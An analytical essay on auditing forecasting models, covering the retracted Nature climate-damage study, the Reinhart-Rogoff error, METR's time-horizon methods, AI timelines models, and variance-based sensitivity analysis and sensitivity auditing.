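In April 2024, *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, and applied those estimates to climate projections. According to Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*, they projected that climate change would make global income 19% lower by 2049, a loss six times the cost of limiting warming to the Paris targets. With high emissions, the projected loss reached 62% by 2100, about three times as much as in similar earlier studies.

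Officials soon adopted the estimate. The US government and the World Bank used the paper's analysis and data for financial planning, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, based an update of its climate scenarios on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. A bank that used these scenarios could have checked all of its own calculations without examining the regional data.

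In a critique published in Nature in August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang dropped one country at a time from the data. The projections changed only slightly, except when they dropped Uzbekistan. Without it, the projected loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the loss by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%. In the Uzbek figures, the economy apparently shrank by almost 90% in 2000, and some regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. The World Bank's figures show no such swings.

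The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains the collapse of 2000. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports and had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for differences in prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency, so the switch between sources looked like an economic disaster. This explanation does not cover the jumps in 2010.

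There had been earlier chances to notice the problem. One of Nature's anonymous reviewers said they had "a hard time in believing the results", which seemed too large, but approved the paper after some discussion with its authors. In June 2024, *Author Correction* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) fixed tables that printed some values as decimals instead of percentage points, a mistake that did not affect the results. The data and code were public, but rerunning the code on the same data would have reproduced the 19%.

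Kotz and his colleagues responded to the critique by correcting the Uzbek figures, removing growth rates that compared figures from two different sources, and adding a term to the model to control for economic trends unrelated to climate. These three changes lowered the projected loss only from 18.8% to 17.4%. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), projected annual mid-century damages fell proportionally more, from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, because more of the loss now fell on poorer regions. The damages were now about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times.

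Hsiang objected that the team had changed its method to get the answer it wanted. The institute replied that each change addressed a point the critics had raised. The critics' result and the team's are hard to compare, because the critics removed Uzbekistan and kept the original method, while the team corrected Uzbekistan's data and also changed the method. An auditor would want to see the result of the original method with the corrected data, and then the effect of each further change by itself. The institute's summary gives only the combined effect of the three changes.

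The team tested the revised model without Uzbekistan, and the result stayed within the main range of uncertainty. This is only limited reassurance, because the revised range of 6% to 31% includes the 6% that the critics found when they dropped Uzbekistan from the original model.

The range had widened from 11–29% because of a separate problem, the correlation between neighbouring regions. They tend to have good and bad years together, so data from ten of them contain less information than data from ten unrelated places. If n regions all have correlation r with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent regions. For ten regions with a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Christof Schötz, who works partly at the Potsdam Institute himself, argued in *Matters Arising* (2025) that the original study had underestimated its uncertainty for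 this reason, and that its results were not statistically significant once he corrected for it.

The revised analysis allows for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this did not resolve his objection, because more distant regions can also be correlated if they belong to the same economic zone. The team answered that the correlations weaken with distance. Correcting the data for Uzbekistan does not settle this disagreement, which is about how much the data can show even when every figure is correct.

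The team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too substantial for a correction, and it plans to submit a new version for peer review. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research maintains in *PIK Press Office Response Nature retraction* (2025) that the damage from climate change outweighs the cost of ambitious action against it, and that this agrees with other research. That conclusion may well be right, but the central banks' network had used the paper for a specific estimate of the damage, which is no longer reliable. A number can also stay in circulation after it is retracted. *Global economic exposure to climate change amplified by spatially compounding climate extremes*, a paper from March 2026, still mentions projected income losses of up to 19% within 26 years, which matches the retracted result.

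### A spreadsheet error and one year in New Zealand

Dropping one country at a time would also have exposed the main weakness in *Growth in a Time of Debt*. In this 2010 paper, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin could not reproduce this figure from public data, so they obtained the original spreadsheet. In 2013 they published a corrected average of 2.2% growth.

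The famous mistake was a formula that stopped five rows too early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, but it accounts for only about 0.3 of a percentage point. New Zealand mattered much more. The calculation took each country's average growth in its high-debt years and then averaged the countries. New Zealand had five such years, but the calculation included only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year made up a seventh of the final average, as much as 19 years of British data. Average growth in the other six countries is about 1.2%.

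Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but denied leaving out data selectively. They said the missing years had not been ready when they wrote the paper, and defended giving each country equal weight because otherwise one country with a long period of high debt could dominate the result. They also pointed out that the corrected figures still show slower growth at high debt, at 2.2% compared with 3.2% for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of national income. But this difference is much smaller than the one they originally published, and it doesn't show that debt causes slow growth.

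### How a penalty lengthened METR's horizons

Most AI forecasters take METR's time horizons as given, so anyone auditing their inputs has to check METR's calculations too. METR has about 230 tasks and typically lets each AI system attempt each task eight times. It then fits the curve from the first section, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), to the results. Here h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The best fit is the pair of values that maximises

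L = Σ w × [ S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p) ].

The sum runs over all the tasks, S is the share of attempts that succeeded, and p is the success rate the curve predicts. Confident mistakes lower the sum the most. A failure with a predicted probability of 50% contributes −0.7, but a failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% contributes −6.9. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so sixteen similar tasks count as four. This stops one large family from dominating the fit.

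Until 3 March 2026, METR's program maximised 10L − b² instead. The extra term is a form of regularization, which penalises extreme parameter values so that a fit does not follow the noise in the data too closely. METR explained later that month that it had included the term by mistake. Because the penalty grows with b, the fitted slopes were slightly too shallow.

A shallower slope can change the horizon even when the AI system's results stay the same. Suppose a strong system succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks, and METR has few tasks long enough to show where the system starts to fail. A curve through that point with slope b gives a horizon of 2 × 4^(1/b) hours, which is 8 hours when b = 1 and 9.3 hours when b = 0.9. The effect reverses for a weak system, because most of the tasks are longer than its horizon. If it succeeds on 20% of 2-minute tasks, reducing b from 1 to 0.9 shortens its horizon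 from 30 seconds to 26.

METR's results followed this pattern. When it corrected the mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The mistake had lengthened the horizons of strong systems and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so it also slightly exaggerated the rate of progress. The correction has a fairly small effect on a forecast that starts from a recent model's horizon. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, the forecast date moves later by less than six weeks.

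However, the penalty had generally made 80% horizons too short, so the same correction would give earlier dates in a forecast that starts from an 80% horizon, as the AI 2027 model did.

To find an error like this, an auditor can plot the fitted curve over the raw success rates and check the settings of the fitting software. Some popular statistical packages add a penalty by default, so a program can contain one that nobody deliberately chose.

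### The tasks behind the horizons

METR's horizons also depend on how long it thinks each task takes a person. Where it can, it pays skilled people to do the task and times them. If nobody has completed the task successfully, a researcher estimates the time. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (16%), compared with 6 of 14 (43%) in the previous suite.

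METR checked the estimates against measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours, or 64. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are more likely to be overestimated, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

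METR estimated the effect in two ways. First, it capped every task at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Second, it added extra noise to the task lengths and used the resulting changes in the horizons to extrapolate back to noise-free lengths. This suggested that the true 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 could be 25% to 40% lower than the published figure, although METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. The 80% horizons of leading models should perhaps be about 20% higher.

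Some of METR's other choices make tasks look shorter than they might be. When someone gives up on a task after six hours, METR does not count this as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, because people often failed for unrelated reasons. When several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times. The ordinary average would be about 25% higher. METR acknowledges that such choices could change the horizons by more than a quarter, and thinks applying them consistently matters most.

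A main author of METR's original study argues that errors in task length hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000. A rough calculation supports this. METR's trend of one doubling every 196 days implies about 12.6 doublings between the releases of GPT-2 in February 2019 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If the estimated horizon for Opus 4.5 were twice its true length, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time would rise only from 6.4 months to 7.

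Recent trends are much more fragile. According to the January table, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5 in nine months, or one doubling every 3.7 months. If the second figure were half as large, the doubling time would be 6.4 months and the apparent acceleration would disappear. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the same concern, that systematic errors in the length of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. Forecasts based on the faster recent trend therefore depend heavily on the tasks with the fewest measured times.

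The small number of tasks is also a problem. One critic counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the earlier suite, although the best systems' horizons were mostly in this range during 2025. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can noticeably lengthen a horizon. The critic also pointed out that descriptions of the tasks were public, so AI companies could train their systems on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR replied that it had preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones. It considers the original number sufficient for the long-run trend but agrees that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

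METR later tested the effect of public tasks by dropping all 34 whose instructions and solutions were public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from a few research engineering tasks that Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, it succeeded 100% of the time and Opus 4.5 0%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research engineering ones. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 is good at similar tasks elsewhere. The high scores seem genuine, but a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the most widely quoted horizon of early 2026.

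Replacing tasks can also change the trend. For the January suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, tasks that were easy to cheat on, or scoring errors. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. For the small model's five doublings, that alone shortens the wait from about 18 months to 15. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, since it had no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers the new suite better overall. That seems right, since having more long tasks narrowed the error bars, but some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks.

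### New inputs for Davidson's model

In their December 2025 reply to titotal, the AI 2027 forecasters gave Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model as another example of a forecast that had needed a large correction. They wrote that some of its key parameters seemed to be far off and that fixing the error moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. Their source is probably *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a forum post from early 2025, because its figures match and one commenter thanks Eli Lifland for sending it to them.

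The post changes two inputs. One is the growth of effective computation, which combines the computation used to train an AI system with improvements in algorithms. Davidson's model had it growing about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's later estimates imply about 12-fold. The other is the amount of effective computation needed to automate the whole economy. Davidson's median was about 10^36 operations, according to the model's *Monte Carlo analysis* page. The post lowers this to 2 × 10^32, 5,000 times less.

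| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None (original central settings) | 2040 |
| Faster growth in computation only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The evidence for the two changes differs in quality. Epoch AI estimated the growth rate from data on actual AI systems. The lower requirement depends on a judgement that systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the post says is hard to support with evidence. The post estimates that training such a system took about 10^27 effective operations, partly by inferring the size of commercial models from their prices. It then keeps Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about a million times more computation.

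The exact percentage matters less than Davidson's assumption about the gap. If current systems could automate only 1% of research tasks, the requirement would be 5 × 10^32, or 2.5 times higher. At 12-fold growth a year, AI developers would make up that difference in less than five months, whereas each further factor of ten in the gap would take about 11 months. An auditor should therefore spend more time on the gap, even though it is the one number the update left almost unchanged.

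It is also unclear whether anyone fixed an error. The post presents the changes as an update based on newer evidence, and nobody had mistyped a number or misread a table. Describing the result as a shift in the median is misleading too. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a Monte Carlo median of 2045 for AGI, so 2040 seems to come from a single run with central settings. The post's 2030 is an average of a central, an aggressive and a conservative scenario. With central settings in both cases, the date moved from 2040 to late 2028, slightly more than the forecasters reported.

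The new inputs brought Davidson's forecast forward by more than a decade, while correcting the AI 2027 program pushed its forecast back by about two years. Auditors may miss errors in one direction if they look harder at results they already doubt. Someone who thinks AI forecasts are too aggressive has more reason to check whether METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks than whether its treatment of failed attempts makes tasks look too short. An auditor can guard against this by choosing which inputs to trace before learning how any correction would move the forecast, and by reporting every correction, including those that hardly change the forecast.

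## Testing how far the result depends on the assumptions

An auditor who wants to trace the most influential inputs must first identify them. The usual method is to change one input, rerun the model, put the input back and move on to the next. This is quick but can miss an important input. Suppose a forecasting model has an option for a chip shortage, off by default, and a setting for the length of the shortage, 12 months by default. Raising the length to 24 months changes nothing, because there is no shortage. Turning the shortage on, with the length back at 12 months, delays the predicted date by 12 months. The auditor would conclude that the length is irrelevant and that the delay is at most 12 months, although making both changes delays the date by 24. Modellers say that two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

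Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) argue in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* that changing one assumption at a time is a poor way to test a model. They borrow a comparison with shaking one ladder at a time to find out whether a scaffold made of several ladders is safe. They found that even leading journals publish one-at-a-time tests.

Changing one input at a time also leaves most combinations untried. If a model has ten inputs, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. An auditor who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. For two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square, but for ten it fills only 0.25% of the cube. The auditor therefore never sees what happens when several inputs are extreme together.

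A simple way to test how far a result depends on the assumptions is to change every input in every run. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how modellers at Cornell University did this in 2020. They set a plausible range for each input and ran the model on 2,000 combinations from a Latin hypercube, a design that divides each range into 2,000 slices and uses each slice once. They then fitted a linear equation to estimate each input's average effect on infections. Such an equation doesn't show how much the inputs interact.

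### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures both. It treats the inputs as random and calculates how much of the output's variance each input accounts for. The usual measures are Sobol indices, and the versions below assume that the inputs are independent.

To get the first-order index of an input Xᵢ, we fix it at one value, let all the others vary, and average the output Y. We repeat this for every value of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total:

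Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y).

This is the share of the variance that we would expect to remove by learning the true value of Xᵢ. For the total index, we fix every input except Xᵢ and measure how much the output still varies, on average:

Tᵢ = E( Var[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y).

The total index counts the effect of Xᵢ by itself and its interactions with other inputs. If the index is close to zero, the modeller can fix Xᵢ anywhere in its range without changing the forecast much.

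In the chip example, suppose a shortage has a 50% chance of happening, and its length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months. The variance of the delay is then 60 squared months, of which 36 comes from whether there is a shortage, 12 from its length, and 12 from the interaction. The first-order indices are 60% for the shortage and 20% for the length, and the total indices are 80% and 40%. The auditor who changed one input at a time had found that the length had no influence.

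If the first-order indices add up to nearly 100%, the inputs hardly interact. *How to restart?* (2020), a simulation of Covid-19 spreading in public buildings, reports a sum of 94%. The number of people in the building was the main source of uncertainty, followed by the type of mask.

For most models, the auditor has to estimate the indices from random runs. In one common method, the auditor separately generates two tables of random inputs, A and B, with N rows each. For each input, the auditor copies table A and replaces that input's column with the one from B. The model's results for the same row of A and of the copy then differ only because of that input. Half the average squared difference between these paired results, divided by the variance of the output, estimates the total index. Getting both indices for k inputs takes N × (k + 2) runs. With N = 1,000, that is 10,000 runs for a model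 with eight inputs and 35,000 for one with 33. This many runs is easy for most AI forecasting models but not for a large epidemic simulation.

### Which number deserves more research

The simplest time horizon forecast multiplies two numbers, the doubling time d and the number of doublings n still needed:

arrival time = d × n.

In the AI 2027 model, the 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. A horizon of 15 minutes must double about 10 times to reach Jurkovic's threshold of 250 working hours, and about 16.3 times to reach Lifland's 20,000 hours. For illustration, we can treat 10 and 16.3 as the ends of another 80% range, and assume that the doubling time d and the number of doublings n are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow normal distributions.

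Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances add. The middle 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of its centre, which gives

standard deviation of ln d = ln(9 / 2.5) / 2.56 = 0.50, so its variance is 0.250;

standard deviation of ln n = ln(16.3 / 10) / 2.56 = 0.19, so its variance is 0.036.

The doubling time accounts for 0.250 of the total of 0.286, or 87%. The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold, which spans a factor of 80 in working hours, accounts for only 13%.

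The median arrival time is about 61 months. The table shows how much the 80% range would narrow if one of the two numbers were known to equal its median.

| What is known exactly | 80% range for the arrival time |
|---|---|
| Neither number | 31 to 120 months |
| Number of doublings | 32 to 115 months |
| Doubling time | 47 to 77 months |

Better evidence on the doubling time is therefore far more useful than better evidence on the number of doublings, unless it is much harder to get. If we use the arrival time instead of its logarithm, the first-order indices are 86% for the doubling time and 11% for the number of doublings. The remaining 3% comes from the interaction between them, because an extra doubling adds more months when doublings are slow.

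These percentages depend on the ranges as much as on the model. Lifland's own 80% range for the threshold extended to 1,200 years of work, or about 23 doublings. If we use 10 to 23 doublings instead, the doubling time's share of the variance drops to 70%. An input that the modeller doesn't vary has an index of zero, however important it is. One example is the fixed 10% reduction in successive doubling times in the original AI 2027 program.

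### CovidSim's 940 inputs

Edeling and colleagues, who had reproduced Report 9, also used the newer public version of CovidSim to test how its predictions depend on its inputs. Many of the model's 940 inputs, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the Covid-19 runs. With advice from Imperial's developers, the team tested 60 inputs and kept 19 for the final analysis. They set limits for each input from data or expert opinion and treated every value between those limits as equally likely.

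Even 19 inputs have too many combinations to try them all. Testing three values for each would take more than a billion runs. The team's program began with one value for each input and added more only where they noticeably changed the prediction. This reduced the work to 3,000 supercomputer runs for each of two scenarios. In both scenarios, the government closes schools and orders social distancing when intensive care admissions pass a trigger, and lifts these measures when admissions fall again. The looser scenario has higher triggers and a slightly more infectious virus.

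| | Strict scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the three most influential inputs, each by itself | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance from all 19 inputs, each by itself | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Average variation of the inputs (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average variation of predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The three inputs were the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before an infected person isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The first delay mattered mainly early in the epidemic. *VECMAtk* (2020) tested six inputs of another simulation, for the London borough of Brent, and found that their influence also changed over time. Five had a significant effect on deaths in the first twenty days. An auditor should therefore calculate the indices for the date that matters to the decision.

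According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), government policy can influence the delay before isolation and the effectiveness of distancing. Policy can therefore reduce the uncertainty as well as research can, for example by testing more people to make isolation faster. The article attributes half of the uncertainty to the three inputs, which is true only of the strict scenario. It also describes them as three of 940, but the team calculated sensitivity indices for only 19. If the early selection wrongly left out an influential input, the final analysis could not reveal it.

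Relative to their averages, predicted deaths varied two to three times as much as the inputs, which the team describes as magnifying uncertainty by up to 300%. Amplification of this size is unsurprising in an epidemic model, which multiplies many quantities, and doesn't by itself suggest a defect in the program. Multiplying nine independent inputs that each vary by 0.195 relative to their averages gives a product that varies by 0.63, slightly more than CovidSim's 0.61.

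The more serious problem is that an official can learn little from a single run. In the looser scenario, one run with Imperial's standard inputs reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other reasonable inputs and the same policies, the model can reach that number in under 200 days. In the strict scenario, the average prediction is almost twice the single-run figure, with a small chance of five or six times as many deaths. The study did not test whether Report 9 ranked the possible policies correctly. A ranking can still be correct despite large errors in the number of deaths if those errors affect every policy alike, and the ranking may matter more than the number to a government choosing between policies.

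### Curves that agree about the past

Sobol indices are calculated with the model's equations held fixed. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) compared several versions of an epidemic model. Many sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions but very different numbers of infected and immune people, so matching the available data did not show which version to believe. The researchers varied only four uncertain assumptions, so they regard the differences they found as a lower bound.

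Titotal showed the same thing with METR's time horizons by fitting two three-parameter curves to them. One uses the superexponential formula from the AI 2027 model, in which the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The other puts a quadratic function of time in the exponent, so doublings speed up gradually and the horizon stays finite. Both curves fit the 11 measurements closely, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

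Titotal then drew six possible futures, each with a plausible explanation for any measurements it didn't fit. The dates in the table are from June 2025 and are for the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's central values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
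| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadratic exponent | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at about 10 hours | never | never |

Most of the differences between these rows come from structural uncertainty. Titotal stressed that the six are not equally likely and endorsed none of them. This limits what the exercise can show, since anyone can make a forecast look unreliable by adding curves that nobody believes. The AI 2027 forecasters challenged their critics to do better, and a commenter asked which model people should use for decisions instead. Titotal had declined to offer one in the audit and had advised making plans that would still work if the forecasts were badly wrong.

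An independent analyst later made a more formal comparison, using METR's January 2026 data. The analyst used a method from educational testing to estimate the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each task together, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. Ability was on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon. The average squared error of the predicted success rates was 0.067 for all four shapes, and they predicted left-out results almost equally well. But the curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the others eventually did. A forecaster who uses these data therefore has to choose the shape on other grounds.

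Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the curves might differ more on data going back to 2019. The analyst repeated the comparison with METR's older results added, and the scores were, if anything, closer together. However, adding the systems from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a visible kink in the trend, which a single smooth curve fits poorly.

The same analysis raised a problem with 80% horizons. Tasks that take people equally long vary greatly in difficulty for AI, and one that is a standard deviation harder than average is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. An AI system might therefore succeed on 80% of attempts at a typical two-hour task but on far fewer two-hour tasks chosen at random. The analyst estimated that the best 80% horizon was about 110 minutes if defined by typical tasks and about 6 minutes if defined by randomly chosen ones. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. But a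 statistician who works with METR built a similar model using the random-task definition and got roughly twice METR's figures, probably because he excluded tasks whose length nobody had measured. The choice of definition had less effect on the forecast date, moving the average by less than a year in one example with a threshold of 125 years of work.

### METR's own alternatives

After correcting its regularization mistake in March 2026, METR tested 11 alternatives to its usual method. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. These failures make the whole curve shallower, which distorts the horizons of strong systems in the same way the mistake did.

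METR demonstrated this by changing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. It is awkward to forecast from a measure of ability that can fall when a system does better. Daniel Kokotajlo had already noticed this in December 2025, but guessed that it made little difference in practice.

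Some of METR's alternatives allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, others used a differently shaped curve, and a few followed the success rates without assuming a particular formula. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system predicted them best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate each slope separately. Several other methods, including the original, were about as accurate as one another.

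These differences are small compared with those between the growth curves. If horizons double every four months, a 35% cut moves a forecast by two and a half months, and doubling the 80% horizon moves it by four. METR found that most of the alternative results stayed within its published error bars, which often span a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The date when AI can do month-long tasks depends most on whether doublings continue to take the same time.

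### Thirty-three parameters or eight

In the AI Futures Model, the user can set whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, using one of 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Kokotajlo prefers superexponential growth. When he switched to exponential growth and kept his other settings, full automation of coding came five years later, in 2034. But with the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, exponential growth gave 2030. The effect of the curve's shape depends on the doubling time, so an auditor needs to vary them together.

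According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing this one factor can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa, who wrote the note, thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle its value. His own version has eight parameters and leaves out the time horizon. It needs only two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

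f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v).

S is the efficiency of AI software, L the amount of human research labour, C the available computation, and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that are left, so when AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computation contribute, and a higher β makes further improvements harder to find. E is the value of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f then rises.

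Kwa's model gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. He plotted how this date changes with each parameter while drawing the others at random, which is much better than holding them fixed. The date depends mainly on β and v. He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. By the second equation, C × S must grow about 1,000-fold to go from 50% to 99% automation if 1/v is 1.5, and about 240 million-fold if it is 4.2. The balance between labour and computation matters much less, because both grow quickly in the model.

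From this and other variations, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His own test doesn't quite support this. When 1/v is above 3.6, the median date is 2036 or later, and 3.6 is well within his range. If his distribution peaks in the middle of the range, about a tenth of the draws are above 3.6, so at least one run in twenty should give a date of 2036 or later.

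Kwa conservatively assumes that horizons do not grow superexponentially, that AI never automates quite all of the research, and that AI's work on one task cannot make up for slow human work on another. He still gets a date in the early 2030s, which suggests that the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the AI Futures Model's more dramatic features. The result is weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and describes his parameter values as educated guesses from other timelines models and from asking around. The two models could easily share a mistake.

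The best argument for the larger model is that leaving out a factor is also an assumption. Kwa's model doesn't separate coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, so he says it can't predict how fast AI improves after it automates research. Someone who needs to know how long a government would have to react at that point has to use a more detailed model or guess. The AI Futures Project also argues that writing down every consideration lets others see and change it, which they can't do when a forecaster combines the same considerations intuitively. It acknowledges that only some of its parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

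One reason to prefer a simple model is that it needs fewer of those guesses. Each additional parameter needs a range that somebody can defend, and with enough parameters a modeller can get almost any result. Titotal worked out that even the AI 2027 model's simpler method had about nine parameters for 11 measurements. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* points out that simple models are also easier for officials to understand. It compares a simple epidemic model with one that has extra parameters for transmission. Reasonable changes to those parameters affected the results more than switching to the simple model did, so the paper concludes that the extra detail adds little for setting policy.

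That conclusion doesn't follow if the extra parameters represent real uncertainties. The simple model then gives a narrower range only because it leaves them out. A modeller can guard against this by building both versions and adding detail only where it changes the answer to the question at hand. For the date of automated research, Kwa's eight parameters may be enough, provided that readers don't treat the spread of his results as all of the uncertainty.

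### Who framed the question

Saltelli and colleagues propose extending sensitivity analysis into sensitivity auditing, which examines the whole process of making and using a model. Under their seven rules, an auditor should check whether the mathematics clarifies or obscures the issue, search for hidden assumptions, look for understated uncertainty, find sensitive assumptions before critics do, aim for transparency, "do the right sums", and test all the assumptions together against the main question. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) gives a later version of the rules, in which the auditor also asks what the modeller has "assumed out".

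A Dutch case shows how this differs from calculating Sobol indices. The government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the link were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110. Auditors later listed 35 assumptions behind the estimate and asked a group of experts, including some from the institute, to rank them by influence and judge how well evidence supported each one. The most influential assumptions tended to have the least support. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The government had built that into its question, so no test of the model's parameters would have varied it.

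An auditor can judge how well each number is supported by scoring its pedigree, for example on a scale from direct measurement in a large sample to crude speculation. The auditor can then combine these scores with Sobol indices and first check the numbers that have weak support and a strong effect on the result. In the AI 2027 model, the assumption that each doubling time is 10% shorter than the last would have been among the first to check, once someone had allowed the 10% to vary.

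Auditing can also catch a badly chosen range. Engineers assessing a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in the United States used a model made of 286 smaller ones. They assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators later found chlorine from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the planned store, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The model had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks. Running more sensitivity tests within the original range would not have revealed this.

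For AI forecasts, an auditor would ask why the models focus on when AI will reach a milestone. A government deciding whether to require AI companies to improve their security might care more about how much warning it would get, or which measures are worth taking whatever the date. The auditor would also list what the modellers left out. Lifland names shortages of training data and the automation of chip production, and titotal adds regulation, investment and public uptake of AI.

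Saltelli (2024), in *Thoughts on Abandon Statistical Significance 5 years on*, says that an audit should also cover the developers' motives and biases and the purposes of whoever receives the analysis. He reports that guidelines from European institutions recommend sensitivity auditing. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* describes six applications in fields including public health and education. These illustrate the method but don't test whether officials who use audited models make better decisions.

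Asking about motives is the most questionable part, because a modeller with an obvious interest may still have the right number. Saltelli and colleagues retell a story about estimates of AIDS deaths in South Africa in 1999, which ranged from 92,000 to 250,000, and suggest that the prospect of funding encourages alarming figures. At least some of the estimates must have been badly wrong, but the range doesn't show why, or that the lowest was the most accurate. The AI Futures Project has an interest too, since it now campaigns to delay superintelligence, and an early date makes delay seem more urgent. But it has published corrections and a new model that moved its forecast later by years, which is some evidence that its aims do not determine its numbers.

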